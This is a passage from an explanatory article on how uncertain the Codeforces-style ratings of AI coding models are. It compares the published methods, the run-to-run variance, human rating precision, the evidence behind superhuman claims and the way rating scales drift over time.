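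The spread doesn't shrink as the models improve. The 14B model's performance rating was 2631 in Round 1015 and 938 in the Division 1 contest of Round 1024, where it solved no problems despite eight attempts at each. Wang and colleagues say that their models sometimes solve a very hard problem but get stuck on a fairly easy one in the same contest.

Nemotron-Cascade 2's ratings varied much less in Division 2 because the contestants there were too weak to show how good the model was. It would have won 10 of the 29 rounds, but its rating in the 29 never exceeded 2260. First place in Round 1000 gave it a rating of 2200, nearly the same as the 2202 it got for 47th place in Round 1019.

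The Division 2 rounds also make the average over all 40 contests look more precise than it is. That average is 2320 with a standard error of 65, which gives a 95% interval of about 2190 to 2450. The interval excludes 2761, the same model's average against stronger fields. The standard error measures only how much the average would change with another 40 contests of the same mix, so it doesn't include the error from using an unsuitable mix.

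The standard deviation on the 11 harder contests is 578, which is above Quan and colleagues' range. With that spread, a rating based on twelve contests would have an interval of about 330 points on either side. Strong systems need to be tested on harder contests, so the 170 to 283 points calculated above may understate the uncertainty in their ratings.

### What *When Elo Lies* measured

The same model can also receive very different published ratings because developers choose different settings. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which was rated 2029 at its initial release and 1530 in a later report on the same version. By the win formula, a contestant rated 2029 beats one rated 1530 about 95% of the time.

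Luck is unlikely to explain the 499-point gap. If each rating had come from 12 contests with the usual spread, the difference between them would have a standard error of 120 to 200 points, so the gap would be at least 2.4 standard errors. A change in the contests or the submission rules seems more likely. The 142-point gap between the two ratings DeepSeek published for V4-Pro could easily be luck if each rating came from 12 contests.

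*When Elo Lies*, by a different group from the one behind *LiveCodeBench Pro*, tested which settings matter. The researchers collected 79 contests held between February and September 2025 and kept the 37 in which they could check every problem themselves. These contained 260 problems, for which they assembled 13,691 tests, mostly written by language models. They evaluated DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. Each of their three experiments used only eight contests, two from each division.

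**Submission order.** Only failures before a correct submission lower the score, so if a model writes several programs for a problem and only some are right, its score depends on which it submits first. Zheng, Dong and colleagues compared the best case, in which the model submits a correct program first, with the worst, in which it submits all the wrong ones first. The largest difference in a single contest was 394 points, for Qwen3 235B in a Division 2 round. The average differences were much smaller. For DeepSeek V3.1, they were 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine.

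Real submission orders lie between these extremes. Wang and colleagues remove this source of luck by using the average penalty over all possible orders. If k of N programs are correct, the expected number of failures before the first success is (N − k)/(k + 1). At 50 points per failure, a model with one correct program out of eight loses 3.5 × 50 = 175 points on that problem, and a model with four correct loses 0.8 × 50 = 40.

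DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4. This 1,122-point difference is the most striking number in the paper, but each average covers only two contests. With a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points per contest, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 300 to 500 points. Five models and four divisions also give 30 such differences, and the largest of 30 will usually look impressive.

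A model's rating does depend on the division, as *CODEELO* found for o1-mini with many more contests. Part of the reason is again that the strength of the other contestants limits the rating a model can get. Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2 both averaged 1500.5 in Division 4, although Kimi K2 averaged 2388.5 in Division 1. Both of Wang and colleagues' models would have won two Division 4 contests outright, with ratings of 1522 and 1503 for those wins. The matching averages are therefore probably what a winner gets in Division 4.

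Zheng, Dong and colleagues ran every model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832 in the first run, 1503 in the second and 1483 in the third, a range of 349 points. DeepSeek V3.1's average rose from 1365 in the first run to 1580 in the third. Kimi K2 varied much less, with all three averages between 1919 and 1948. The contests and rules stayed the same, so all of these differences come from run-to-run variation.

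The largest difference between two runs in a single contest was 1,348 points, when DeepSeek V3.1 solved one problem in a Division 1 round on one attempt and none on another. Almost everyone in a Division 1 field is rated above 1900, so a system that solves nothing finishes last among strong contestants and gets a rating around 1000. Solving one problem puts it ahead of some of them.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues conclude that comparing ratings is unreliable and potentially misleading unless developers standardise and report their settings. The evidence supports this for evaluations with a handful of contests, but is weaker for large ones, since luck on single problems averages out over 50 contests. The team acknowledges that the paper's tests may have let some wrong programs through.

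### How precise is a human's rating?

A person's Codeforces rating is uncertain too, and the update rule determines by how much. The rule moves a rating halfway to R, the rating that matches the geometric mean of the expected and actual places. In the upper part of the standings, a given change in rating multiplies the expected place by a roughly constant factor. The geometric mean therefore corresponds to a rating about halfway between the old rating and the performance rating. Moving halfway to that point covers about a quarter of the distance, so

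new rating ≈ ¾ × old rating + ¼ × performance rating

tourist's fifth place in the earlier example fits this fairly well. It implied a performance rating about 300 points below his rating, and he lost nearly 90.

Now suppose that the person's skill stays constant and that their performance ratings vary around it with variance V (the square of the standard deviation). If the old rating has variance v, the new one has variance (9/16)v + (1/16)V. After many contests the variance settles where these are equal:

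v = (9/16)v + (1/16)V, so v = V/7

An ordinary average of seven contests also has variance V/7, so a Codeforces rating provides about as much evidence as seven contests, whether the person has entered 30 or 300. The latest contest has a weight of 25%, the one before it 19%, and the last seven together 87%.

The win formula implies a standard deviation of 223 points for one contest, so the standard error of an established human rating is 223/√7, or about 84 points. The 95% interval extends about 165 points either side. A person's rating could rise or fall by a hundred points over a few months without any change in skill.

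*CODEELO* (Quan et al.) argues in an appendix that averaging contests gives a more precise rating than the one Codeforces calculates. It assumes that each contest moves the rating halfway to the performance rating, and it states that the variance then converges to V, the variance of a single contest. Under that assumption, the variance converges to V/3, the solution of v = ¼v + ¼V. The assumption also gives the latest contest too much weight. Codeforces moves the rating halfway to a value, R, that already contains half of the old rating, so the latest contest counts for only a quarter of the new rating and the variance converges to V/7. Averaging is still more precise, since an average over 54 contests has a variance of V/54. If the performances vary equally, its standard error is about 2.8 times smaller than that of an ordinary Codeforces rating.

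A comparison between a person and an AI system has to include the uncertainty of both ratings. Suppose the system has competed in 12 contests, which gives its rating a standard error of 87 to 144 points, and the person's rating has a standard error of 84 points. The gap between the two ratings then has a standard error of about 120 to 167 points, and its 95% interval extends 240 to 330 points on either side of the estimate.

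Codeforces could make human ratings steadier by giving each contest less weight, but they would then respond more slowly when people improve. With a weight of one quarter, the rating of someone who gains 20 points of skill per contest trails their skill by about 60 points. But an AI model's skill is fixed once its developer stops training it, so every contest it attempts counts equally, and its rating can become more precise than any human's.

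### Ratings that carry their own uncertainty

Some rating systems also store a measure of how uncertain each player's rating is. The best known is Glicko, which Mark Glickman designed as an improvement on Elo. Its measure, the rating deviation, starts high for a newcomer and falls as results come in. The higher the deviation, the more a single result changes the player's rating. The deviation grows again while a player is inactive, because their skill may have changed. The Codeforces rule has no equivalent and gives a contest about the same weight for a beginner as for a veteran.

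Elo-MMR extends the idea to contests with thousands of entrants. If σ is the uncertainty before a contest, β the standard deviation of one performance and γ the typical change in skill between contests, the uncertainty afterwards is approximately given by

1/σ_new² = 1/(σ² + γ²) + 1/β²

The γ² term makes the old rating less certain, and the 1/β² term adds the evidence from one new contest. The number of opponents doesn't appear in the formula.

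Ebtekar and Liu test their system partly on simulated players, for whom β is 200 points, γ is 35 and the initial uncertainty is 300. With these values, the formula gives an uncertainty of about 167 points after one contest and 94 after five, and it then levels off at about 80. At that point the rating contains about six contests' worth of evidence, close to the seven that the Codeforces rule implies. For an AI model that never changes, γ is zero and the uncertainty keeps falling.

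Elo-MMR also limits the effect of a single unusual result by giving less weight to a performance the further it is from the player's rating. Codeforces puts no upper limit on how much one contest can change a player's rating. This difference could matter for systems like the 14B Nvidia model, whose performance ratings ranged from 938 to 2673.

Ebtekar and Liu ran several rating systems on 1,087 past Codeforces contests and counted how often the higher-rated of two people finished ahead of or tied with the other. Codeforces' own ratings were right 78.3% of the time. Elo-MMR, which stores an uncertainty with each rating, was right 78.6% of the time, a small gain. The stored uncertainty is more useful for judging whether a gap between two ratings is large enough to trust.

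### Which AI ratings come with an interval

Zhou and colleagues publish 95% intervals for both of their ratings of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The interval for a single attempt per problem is 2716 to 2974, and the interval for the full selection procedure starts at 3049. The two don't overlap, so the improvement from the selection procedure is larger than luck would explain.

Quan and colleagues give a typical standard error for *CODEELO* instead of a separate interval for each model. The two Nvidia papers list every contest result, so readers can calculate their own intervals, as in the table above.

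An uncertainty interval calculated from results covers chance variation in the contests, problems or runs. It doesn't cover choices that shift every contest's result in the same direction, such as how many attempts the system gets or when it is assumed to submit its solutions. For example, more contests wouldn't have closed the gap between o4-mini's one-attempt and ten-attempt ratings in *LiveCodeBench Pro*.

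The interval around the full selection procedure's rating of 3256 is also lopsided, extending about 200 points below the rating and 400 above it. The system had only about three misses, so there is little evidence of how much harder the problems would have to be before it failed. On the May 2026 list of human ratings, the lower end is more than 300 points below tenth place and the upper end is just above second place.

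## Does a rating above nearly all humans mean better than the best humans?

A system rated above nearly all humans is usually not better than the best humans. It can outrank 99.8% of competitors and still lose to the very best almost every time, because ratings within the top 0.2% span more than a thousand points.

### How percentiles hide the top of the scale

OpenAI's results in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* show how this happens. The first four rows of the table give the steps between successive OpenAI systems. The last row gives the step from o3 to the best human, jiangly, who is rated 3898 and ranked first in a top-ten list shown beside the Codeforces post *Deepseek Threat?*. That list seems to date from early 2025, about when OpenAI published its paper.

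| Step | Ratings | Points gained | Share of competitors passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 808 to 1258 | 450 | 51% |
| o1-preview to o1 | 1258 to 1673 | 415 | 27% |
| o1 to o1-ioi with full selection | 1673 to 2214 | 541 | 9% |
| o1-ioi to o3 | 2214 to 2724 | 510 | 1.8% |
| o3 to the best human | 2724 to 3898 | 1174 | 0.2% |

Each of the first four steps gives a similar advantage in a contest. By the win formula, the system after each step would finish above the one before it 92% to 96% of the time. The percentile barely changes on the fourth step only because few people have ratings that high. The final step, from o3 to jiangly, is more than twice as large as any of the others, and o3 would finish above jiangly about once in 860 contests.

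OpenAI's paper concludes that more training and more computing at test time bring the models close to matching the world's best humans, but it notes in an appendix that the very best competitors remain much stronger than o3. The percentile is consistent with the conclusion, and the 1,174 points with the appendix.

Percentiles are also coarse near the top of the rankings. OpenAI's figures, the 99.8th percentile and the top 200, imply about 100,000 active competitors. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) instead puts a rating of 2700 above about 99.9% of competitors. The difference looks like rounding, but it halves the number of people ahead, from 200 to 100. Among 100,000 people, 23rd place (DeepSeek's figure for V4-Pro) is the 99.98th percentile and first place is the 99.999th, so both round to 100 at one decimal place.

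### Gemini 3 Deep Think's 3455

Deep Think is a specialised reasoning mode of Google's Gemini 3. The February 2026 announcement, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, calls the model's Codeforces rating of 3455 "staggering" but doesn't explain where it came from. A separate note, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), reports that the test used 222 problems, which were all those from Codeforces contests between April and October 2025 with a rating above 1500 on clist.by, a separate contest-listing site. The model had one attempt at each problem, and Google DeepMind computed the result itself.

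The note leaves out the number of contests, the formula that produced the rating, the assumed solving time, an interval, and whether the model's training data ended before April 2025. If it didn't, some of the solutions may have been in that data.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues collected 571 problems from 79 contests over an overlapping period of eight months. At that rate, seven months would have about 500 problems from 70 contests, so Google DeepMind's 222 problems are probably what remained of several dozen contests after it dropped the easier half. That is a much broader test than the 12 contests OpenAI used for o3.

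Leaving out the easy problems also makes it impossible to calculate a contest score and place in the standings without assuming that the model solved them all. Google DeepMind may therefore have fitted the rating to the problems solved, as *LiveCodeBench Pro* does. The easy problems would add almost nothing to such an estimate, since under the win formula, a system rated 3455 would fail a problem rated 1500 about once in 77,000 tries. But real models sometimes fail easy problems, and a test that leaves those problems out can't detect these failures.

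If the rating did come from the problems, the earlier standard-error formula for independent comparisons gives a rough interval, with problems in place of opponents. OpenAI's test set for o3 had 74 problems rated above 1500. Suppose Google's 222 problems, three times as many, had the same mix of difficulty. The standard error would be about 46 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 3365 to 3545.

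The real interval is probably wider, because the rating depends mostly on a minority of the problems, and those have the least reliable ratings. Nine-tenths of the evidence in this calculation comes from problems rated above 3000, because a system at 3455 solves nearly everything below that. Google's set included every contest, and the contests for weaker divisions have few problems that hard.

DeepSeek disclosed much more about V4-Pro's rating of 3206. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the test used 114 problems from 14 Division 1 contests held from May to November 2025. The model wrote 32 programs for each problem, and DeepSeek drew ten at random and submitted them in random order until one passed. Solved problems earned median human scores, as in OpenAI's method. DeepSeek calculated the expected performance rating for each contest over all possible draws and orders, then averaged the 14 ratings.

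Even after averaging over draws, the rating still depends partly on which 14 contests were in the test. If the ratings varied between contests by 300 to 500 points, as they did for most models in *CODEELO*, the standard error would be 80 to 134 points. DeepSeek's April model card also lists GPT-5.4 at 3168 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3052. The 38-point gap between V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 is less than half the smaller standard error, although testing both on the same contests would make the comparison somewhat more reliable.

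DeepSeek's later figure, 3471 for V4.1-Flash, is harder to assess because the evaluation set-up in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the Codeforces test only as an internal benchmark. Taken at face value, the rating implies that V4.1-Flash would finish above Gemini 3 Deep Think 52% of the time, which is too close to even to show which is better.

### Ten people over 416 points

Codeforces shows its top ten on most of its pages, so dated copies of the list exist. The table compares the lists of 26 April and 26 May 2026. The last column applies the win formula to a system rated 3455 against the person listed in May.

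| Place | 26 April 2026 | 26 May 2026 | Chance that a system at 3455 finishes above the person listed in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benq 3792 | Benq 3792 | 13% |
| 2 | VivaciousAubergine 3647 | VivaciousAubergine 3647 | 25% |
| 3 | Kevin114514 3603 | jiangly 3631 | 27% |
| 4 | jiangly 3583 | Kevin114514 3574 | 34% |
| 5 | strapple 3515 | maroonrk 3521 | 41% |
| 6 | tourist 3470 | strapple 3515 | 41% |
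| 7 | dXqwq 3436 | Radewoosh 3461 | 49% |
| 8 | Radewoosh 3415 | tourist 3428 | 54% |
| 9 | Otomachi_Una 3413 | turmax 3378 | 61% |
| 10 | Um_nik 3376 | Um_nik 3376 | 61% |

In May, seven people had ratings above 3455. The 13% against Benq comes from a gap of 3792 − 3455 = 337 points:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(337/400)) = 1 / (1 + 6.96) = 0.126

So Gemini 3 Deep Think, if its rating is right, would finish above Benq in about one contest out of eight.

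The top ten competitors' ratings span 416 points, and a range of similar width lower down contains far more people. In the 2024 data from 123gjweq2, about 35,000 of the 89,352 competitors fell between the median rating of 1143 and a rating of 1600, which is 457 points higher and roughly the top 11%. Ratings within the top ten are also unevenly spaced. In May, Benq was 145 points ahead of second place, while second place was only 132 points ahead of sixth.

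Adding 100 points to a rating of 3455 would put the system fifth on either date, while subtracting 100 would put it behind all ten people. Its chance of finishing above Benq would range from 7% to 20%. Since 100 points is about the half-width of the optimistic interval above, we can't tell from this evidence whether the system would rank fifth or outside the top ten.

The system's place can also change while its rating stays the same. A rating of 3455 was behind six people on the April list and seven on the May list, because Radewoosh had gained 46 points and maroonrk had appeared in fifth place, even though tourist had slipped to 3428. turmax's rating changed more. Two days before Codeforces Round 1094, which was over by 26 April, turmax was fifth on Codeforces at 3559. By 26 April turmax had dropped out of the top ten, where the lowest rating was 3376, and so had lost at least 183 points.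 A month later turmax was back in the top ten at 3378.

### Who is the best human?

Benq's rating of 3792 is also an estimate. An established human rating has a standard error of about 84 points under the win formula, and the highest rating on the list is more likely than not to be inflated by luck.

Suppose ten players all have a true skill of exactly 3500, and each rating has a standard error of 100. The ratings will differ by luck alone. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top rating will be near 3650 and the lowest near 3350. The top-rated player would appear to be the clear leader despite being no better than the others, and a different player might lead a month later.

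The real top ten can't be ten equals. With a standard error of 84, luck alone would spread ten equal players over about 260 points, and they are spread over 416. For unequal players the bias is smaller, and the shape of the rating distribution gives an idea of its size. The share of competitors above a given rating falls from 0.8% at 2400 to 0.07% at 3000, about elevenfold over 600 points. At any high rating, then, there are more people with slightly lower skill who have been lucky than people with higher skill who have been unlucky. If the numbers fall off at a steady exponential rate, a rating overstates its holder's skill on average by that rate multiplied by the variance of the rating:

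(ln 11.4 / 600) × 84² ≈ 29 points

Taking 29 points off Benq's rating raises Deep Think's chance of beating Benq from 13% to about 15%. Even taking off the full 154 points from the example with ten equals would raise it only to 26%. The bias therefore makes the best human look a little harder to beat than they are, but it's too small to explain the gap between that person and a system rated 3455.

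The same bias affects AI ratings if a developer tries several settings or versions and announces the best result.

Luck inflates peak ratings more than ratings at a fixed date, because a peak is the highest of one person's ratings over many dates. If someone's skill never changes and their rating has a standard error of 84 points, their highest rating over 50 contests will probably be about 165 points above their true skill. A person's rating at a fixed date is therefore a fairer target than their peak.

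The choice of date makes a large difference. The contestant tourist was rated 3840 in the early 2025 list and 3428 in May 2026, so a system at 3455 is 385 points below the earlier rating and 27 above the later one. Some of that fall may be luck or a real loss of form, and some may come from changes in the scale itself. Benq rose from eighth place at 3468 to first at 3792. A claim that a system is above a particular person should therefore give the date of that person's rating.

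OpenAI describes the Codeforces leaderboard as a ranking of active participants. A champion who stops entering contests eventually drops off it, so "the best human" on the list means the best person who has competed recently. Six of the ten people on the early 2025 list were missing in May 2026, including orzdevinwang, ksun48 and jqdai0815, who had all been above 3680. Each of these three had either lost more than 300 points or stopped competing, and if they had stopped, their absence is no evidence about how good they are.

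Even those still on the list may not be competing much. Benq, VivaciousAubergine, strapple and Um_nik had the same ratings on 26 April and 26 May. Nearly every contest changes a contestant's rating, so these four almost certainly entered no rated contest that month. Their ratings were estimates from earlier contests, and a system that entered every round that month would probably not have competed against either of the top two.

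### What a rating of 3455 establishes

The weakest meaning of "superhuman", above nearly all humans, requires a true rating of about 3000. Deep Think's reported rating is 455 points higher. Zheng and colleagues estimated in *LiveCodeBench Pro* that assuming instant submission adds 200 to 300 points to a rating. Subtracting 300 points, in case Google DeepMind made an assumption that generous, and another 90 for chance leaves 3065. Having only one attempt per problem would have lowered the model's rating. Unless Deep Think had seen many of the solutions in training, there is good support for the claim that it was better than nearly all human competitors at solving contest problems.

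The rating doesn't support the stronger claim that the system finishes above the best human more than half the time. Deep Think's rating is 337 points below Benq's. With standard errors of 46 for Deep Think and 84 for Benq, the standard error of the gap is about 96, so the gap is about 3.5 standard errors. If Deep Think's own standard error were 130, the gap would still be about two standard errors. Taken at face value, the rating is evidence that in early 2026 Deep Think was not yet as good as the top-rated human.

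That conclusion assumes the win formula holds between a language model and people it has never competed against. o3's uneven results showed that a model can be far less consistent than the formula assumes. Seven or eight people are too few to show whether the formula fails in the same way at a rating of 3455, and in simulated contests against old standings, the model and the people don't compete directly.

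In live contests, other systems have since done better against top humans than Deep Think's rating would have suggested. An OpenAI system solved two problems that none of the 12 human finalists could at the 2026 finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). An Nvidia system outscored the top human at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, by 535.4 points to 498.27 (Ginsburg, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026).

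## What rating does a first place or a perfect score imply?

A first place shows that a system's rating is probably above some value, but it gives no upper limit, because a far better system would also have finished first. The same is true of a perfect score on a set of problems. Any single rating that a developer reports for such a result therefore depends partly on what the developer assumed about the upper limit.

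### Why a winner has no finite rating

Rank insertion gives a winner the rating at which the expected number of opponents finishing ahead is zero. The win formula gives every opponent some chance of beating a contestant with any finite rating, so the winner's implied rating is infinite.

The same problem arises in tools for human contestants. meooow25's *Carrot*, a browser extension that predicts Codeforces rating changes, defines a contestant's performance as the rating that their result would have left unchanged. No finite rating meets that condition for a winner. A commenter on a 2024 post by the Codeforces user galen_colin wanted to track top performances and used second place instead of first, because the figure for first is "somewhat ill-defined".

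Codeforces avoids infinite ratings because the geometric mean in Mirzayanov's rule stays above 1 even for a winner. A winner's mean exceeds 1 by at most half as much as their expected place does. Lowering the expected place to that mean takes about 120 rating points, and Codeforces awards half of them. However high their rating, a contestant who wins every round therefore gains about 60 points each time, before a small adjustment against inflation. Ten wins in a row add about 600 points and twenty add about 1,200, so an unbeaten contestant's rating mostly reflects how many rounds they have entered.

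The formula printed in *CODEELO* leaves out the "plus one", and so it gives winners a finite rating. It looks for the rating at which one person would be expected to finish ahead, which is what the full formula does for second place. If all n opponents have a rating of 1600, the result is

r = 1600 + 400 × log₁₀(n − 1)

First place among 1,000 such people implies a rating of about 2800, and first place among 10,000 implies about 3200. The opponents are equally strong in both cases, so the 400-point difference comes only from their number.

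### How much one place is worth

Near the top of the standings, halving the number of people ahead adds 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points. Against the 1,000 people rated 1600, ninth place gives a performance rating of about 2440, fifth gives 2560, third gives 2680 and second gives 2800. In the middle of the same standings, moving up one place adds less than a point. *CODEELO*'s rating for a winner could therefore have been 120 points lower if one opponent had done well enough to finish ahead.

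Other rating systems treat places similarly. *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder Single Round Matches* (2019), which proposes ratings for another contest site, measures performance on a logarithmic scale of rank. On this scale, moving from second to first counts as much as moving from 200th to 100th. The winner's result is finite only because the scale treats first place as an ordinary step up from second.

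Ebtekar and Liu keep a winner's performance rating finite in Elo-MMR by treating the contestant's own earlier rating as an opponent with whom they tied. On the win formula's scale, someone who beats 1,000 people rated 1600 gets a performance of about 2800 if their own earlier rating was also 1600, about 2950 if it was 2800, and just over 3500 if it was 3500. This method is reasonable for people, whose earlier ratings come from real contests. A new AI system has no earlier contests, so its developer would have to choose an earlier rating for it.

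### What a win rules out

A win is still good evidence against low ratings. The Plackett–Luce model, a standard way to extend the win formula from pairs to whole fields, gives the chance that a contestant rated r finishes first:

P(first) = 10^(r/400) / ( 10^(r/400) + Σ 10^(r_j/400) ), summing over all opponents

With only one opponent, this is the win formula. The chance of winning keeps rising towards one as r increases, so a win can only rule out ratings that are too low, meaning those at which winning would have been very unlikely. A reasonable floor is the rating that gives a 1 in 20 chance of winning, which is always about 510 points below the rating that gives an even chance.

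| Field | Rating for a first place by *CODEELO*'s formula | Floor from one win |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people rated 1600 | 2800 | 2290 |
| 10,000 people rated 1600 | 3200 | 2690 |
| The ten highest-rated people in May 2026 | 3950 | 3470 |

Finishing first against ten very strong opponents gives a rating floor almost 800 points higher than finishing first against 10,000 average ones. Adding the 10,000 average opponents to the field of ten would raise the floor by only about two points. We can therefore infer very little from a first place out of 15,000 until we know who the strongest entrants were.

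These floors assume that the system's results vary about as much as the win formula implies. If they vary more than a typical human's, as those of the small Nvidia models did, a weaker system will win by luck more often, so the true floor is lower.

The floor also applies only to a contest chosen in advance. A system with a 5% chance of winning each contest has a 51% chance of winning at least one out of 14, so a developer who tests it on 14 contests and reports only the best result has very little evidence of a high rating.

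Some organisers cap ratings. AtCoder's *Changes to the Rated Cap of ARC Div.1* (2025) raises the highest possible performance in one of its contest series from 3200 to 3400. With such a cap, readers can at least see that 3400 means "3400 or more".

### A perfect score on a set of problems

Estimators based on solved problems have the same weakness. Suppose a system attempts ten problems rated 3500 and solves them all. A higher assumed rating always makes this result more probable, so only the prior keeps the estimate finite.

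| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Estimated rating after solving ten out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 500 | 3910 |
| 3100 | 500 | 3980 |
| 3100 | 1000 | 4190 |
| 3100 | 2000 | 4400 |

The second row uses the prior that Zhou and colleagues chose for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The third row keeps the same mean but assumes less knowledge about the system, which raises the estimate by 210 points. All four rows use the same results, so the differences between their estimates come entirely from the prior.

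A standard error doesn't reveal the problem. Zheng and colleagues calculate theirs from how sharply the fit worsens around the best estimate, which gives about 210 points for the second row. The data don't rule out a true rating of 4800, because a system with that rating would solve all ten problems more than 99% of the time, but a reader who saw 3980 ± 210 would assume that they did.

The results alone support a lower bound on the rating. To have at least a 5% chance of solving all ten problems, a system needs a 74% chance on each, which means a rating of about 3680. This bound doesn't depend on a prior, but it assumes that the problem ratings are right and that successes are independent, so that one bad day wouldn't hurt performance on several problems at once.

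Even with a nearly perfect score, part of a rating estimate can depend on the prior. Zhou and colleagues' selection procedure solved 70 of 73 problems and received a rating of 3256, with an interval that extends up to 3655. To get the interval, they drew 73 problems at random from their set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rating. They did this 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. About 4.7% of such draws include none of the three failures, since (70/73)^73 ≈ 0.047, and the interval cuts off only the top 2.5%. The upper end therefore almost certainly comes from draws with a perfect score, where the prior determines the rating. With a wider prior, the same 73 results would have given a higher upper end.

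### Why problem ratings stop at 3500

If no contestant solves a Codeforces problem, the results put no upper limit on its difficulty rating, just as they put no upper limit on the rating of a contestant who beats everyone else.

Codeforces now imposes a fixed limit on problem ratings. In 2020, a user asked Mirzayanov about two problems from the same round, one rated 3400 that only Um_nik had solved and one rated 3600 that tourist and maroonrk had solved. The reply, evidently from Mirzayanov, said that both were now rated 3500 because the site had started raising ratings below 800 to 800 and lowering ratings above 3500 to 3500, and that ratings weren't very reliable for extremely easy or hard problems. Before the change, a problem that nobody had solved during its contest could be rated 3700, even if more than a hundred people had solved it since.

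A problem rating of 3500 therefore means "3500 or harder". In May 2026, Codeforces listed six people with ratings above 3500. By the official numbers, each of them had a better than even chance of solving any given problem on the site.

The limit distorts estimates for strong systems whether they solve a problem or fail to. Suppose a problem's true difficulty is 3900 and a system's true rating is 3700. The system would solve the problem 24% of the time, but the problem's published rating of 3500 implies 76%. A success therefore raises the system's estimated rating too little, and a failure, which is more likely, lowers it too much.

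A few problems that nobody officially solved during their contests have ratings that are far too low. galen_colin found two rated 2000 and 1900, although such problems normally get 3500. They appear to be the same two that o3 failed in over a thousand tries. galen_colin suggests that the site may count solutions submitted after the contest. rainboy was the first person to solve both. They work through contests from the hardest problem backwards, so their rating is below 2300, far lower than their skill on hard problems.

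### When everyone solves everything

A system that solves every problem in a round can still finish behind others who did the same, because the time taken then decides their order. It isn't unusual for several people to solve everything. According to snuke's *Changes to ARC in 2026*, AtCoder aims for 5 to 20 rated participants to solve every problem in the middle tier of its regular contests, and for 10 to 50 to do so in the easiest tier.

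In an example two-hour Codeforces round, the five problems are worth 500, 1000, 1500, 2250 and 3000 points. A very strong human solves them after 3, 10, 25, 55 and 100 minutes with no failed attempts, and scores 6359. The table shows how the score of an AI system that also solves all five at the first attempt depends on when it submits them.

| When the system submits | Score | Against the human's 6359 |
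|---|---|---|
| All five in the first minute | 8217 | Ahead |
| All five after 27 minutes | 7359 | Ahead |
| All five after an hour | 6270 | Behind |
| One every 27 minutes | 3522 | Far behind |

Zhou and colleagues' procedure takes 27 minutes per problem when its calls run in parallel. If the developer has enough computers to work on all five problems at once, the system wins easily. If the system must solve the problems one at a time, it produces the same programs but finishes the fifth 15 minutes after the round ends.

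Under the median-score rule in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, solving every problem doesn't guarantee first place, since people who solve everything tend to be faster than the median on the easy problems. The rule also can't score a problem that no human solved, because there is no median to use.

Whether a rating earned by speed means the same as one earned by solving harder problems depends on who earned it. Among humans, the two skills are closely linked, because someone who finishes four problems quickly has more time for the fifth, and quick solutions usually come from understanding the problem well. Contest ratings have always rewarded both, so it's fair to call a system that wins on speed better at contests.

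But once a system solves every problem, its speed no longer shows whether it could solve harder ones. If two systems solve every problem in every round and one always finishes ten minutes sooner, the faster one wins every time, and the win formula can only describe this with an infinite gap between their ratings. Yet the results give no evidence that the faster system could solve a harder problem than the other, and the developer of the slower one might close the gap by renting more computers.

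Solving a problem that no human contestant solved, as OpenAI's system did at the 2026 AtCoder finals, is stronger evidence of depth, because no assumption about the system's timing can explain it away. But people who can't solve a problem in a two- or three-hour contest may still be able to solve it with more time. One of the problems galen_colin complained about had no solutions in its contest, and galen_colin later solved it in six to eight hours.

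### How to report results at the top

Developers can report a first place or a perfect score most clearly as a lower bound. For a first place, they should also give the number of entrants, the ratings of the strongest, and the assumed submission times. Readers can check a claim like "First against the ten highest-rated humans, so probably above 3470", whereas "rated 3950" doesn't show the formula used to calculate it.

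A developer reporting a perfect score should give the number of problems, their ratings, and how many are at the 3500 limit. A developer who also publishes a single estimate should state the prior and show how the estimate changes with a wider one. In the ten-problem example, the developer would report "above about 3680", with a single estimate of 3980 or 4190 depending on the prior.

Averages need the same care, because one win among ordinary results can go unnoticed. OpenAI's maximum-likelihood method handles this fairly well, since its estimate stays finite as long as someone beat the system in at least one contest. A developer that averages separate performance ratings must instead choose a number for each win. DeepSeek averaged over 14 contests for V4-Pro. In an average of that size, choosing a value 400 points higher for one win raises the final rating by about 29 points. Doing so for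 five wins would raise it by more than 140, about the gap between the top two humans in May 2026.

A better solution is to make the test harder. A rating estimate has an upper limit only if the system sometimes fails, so a system that wins every round or solves every problem must be tested against stronger opponents or on harder problems before the estimate is very informative.

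## Does the same rating mean the same skill in different years?

An AI system's rating is calculated from the ratings of the people in the contests it attempts, so if their ratings drift over the years, the system's rating drifts too. The formula for predicting wins can't correct for this because it uses only the gap between two ratings. If Codeforces gave everyone 500 extra points, its predictions would stay the same. A rating measures someone against the people competing at the time, so a 2400 in 2016 may not reflect the same skill as a 2400 in 2026.

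Ratings inflate when a given number represents less skill than before, and deflate when it represents more. Fred Batty, who recalculated the ratings of the contest site Topcoder in *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder Single Round Matches*, treats a steady scale as a defining requirement of Elo's system. Keeping the scale steady takes extra rules, because several ordinary events shift it.

### What moves the scale

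Rating points mostly pass from one contestant to another, so the scale shifts when people leave with more or fewer points than they brought in. Until May 2020, every new Codeforces account started at 1500. If a beginner whose results fit a rating of 1200 joined, lost 300 points over a few rounds and quit, the people who finished ahead would have kept those points without having improved. On Topcoder, where everyone started at 1200, the 82,174 newcomers in Batty's data lost an average of 185 points in their first round under the site's own system.

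Strong people who leave have the opposite effect. Someone who joined at 1500, climbed to 3000 and retired took 1,500 points out of circulation.

If better teaching improved every competitor equally, standings and ratings would stay the same, but a 1500 would stand for more skill than before. Regulars who keep practising may therefore see no gain in their ratings, because everyone around them is practising too.

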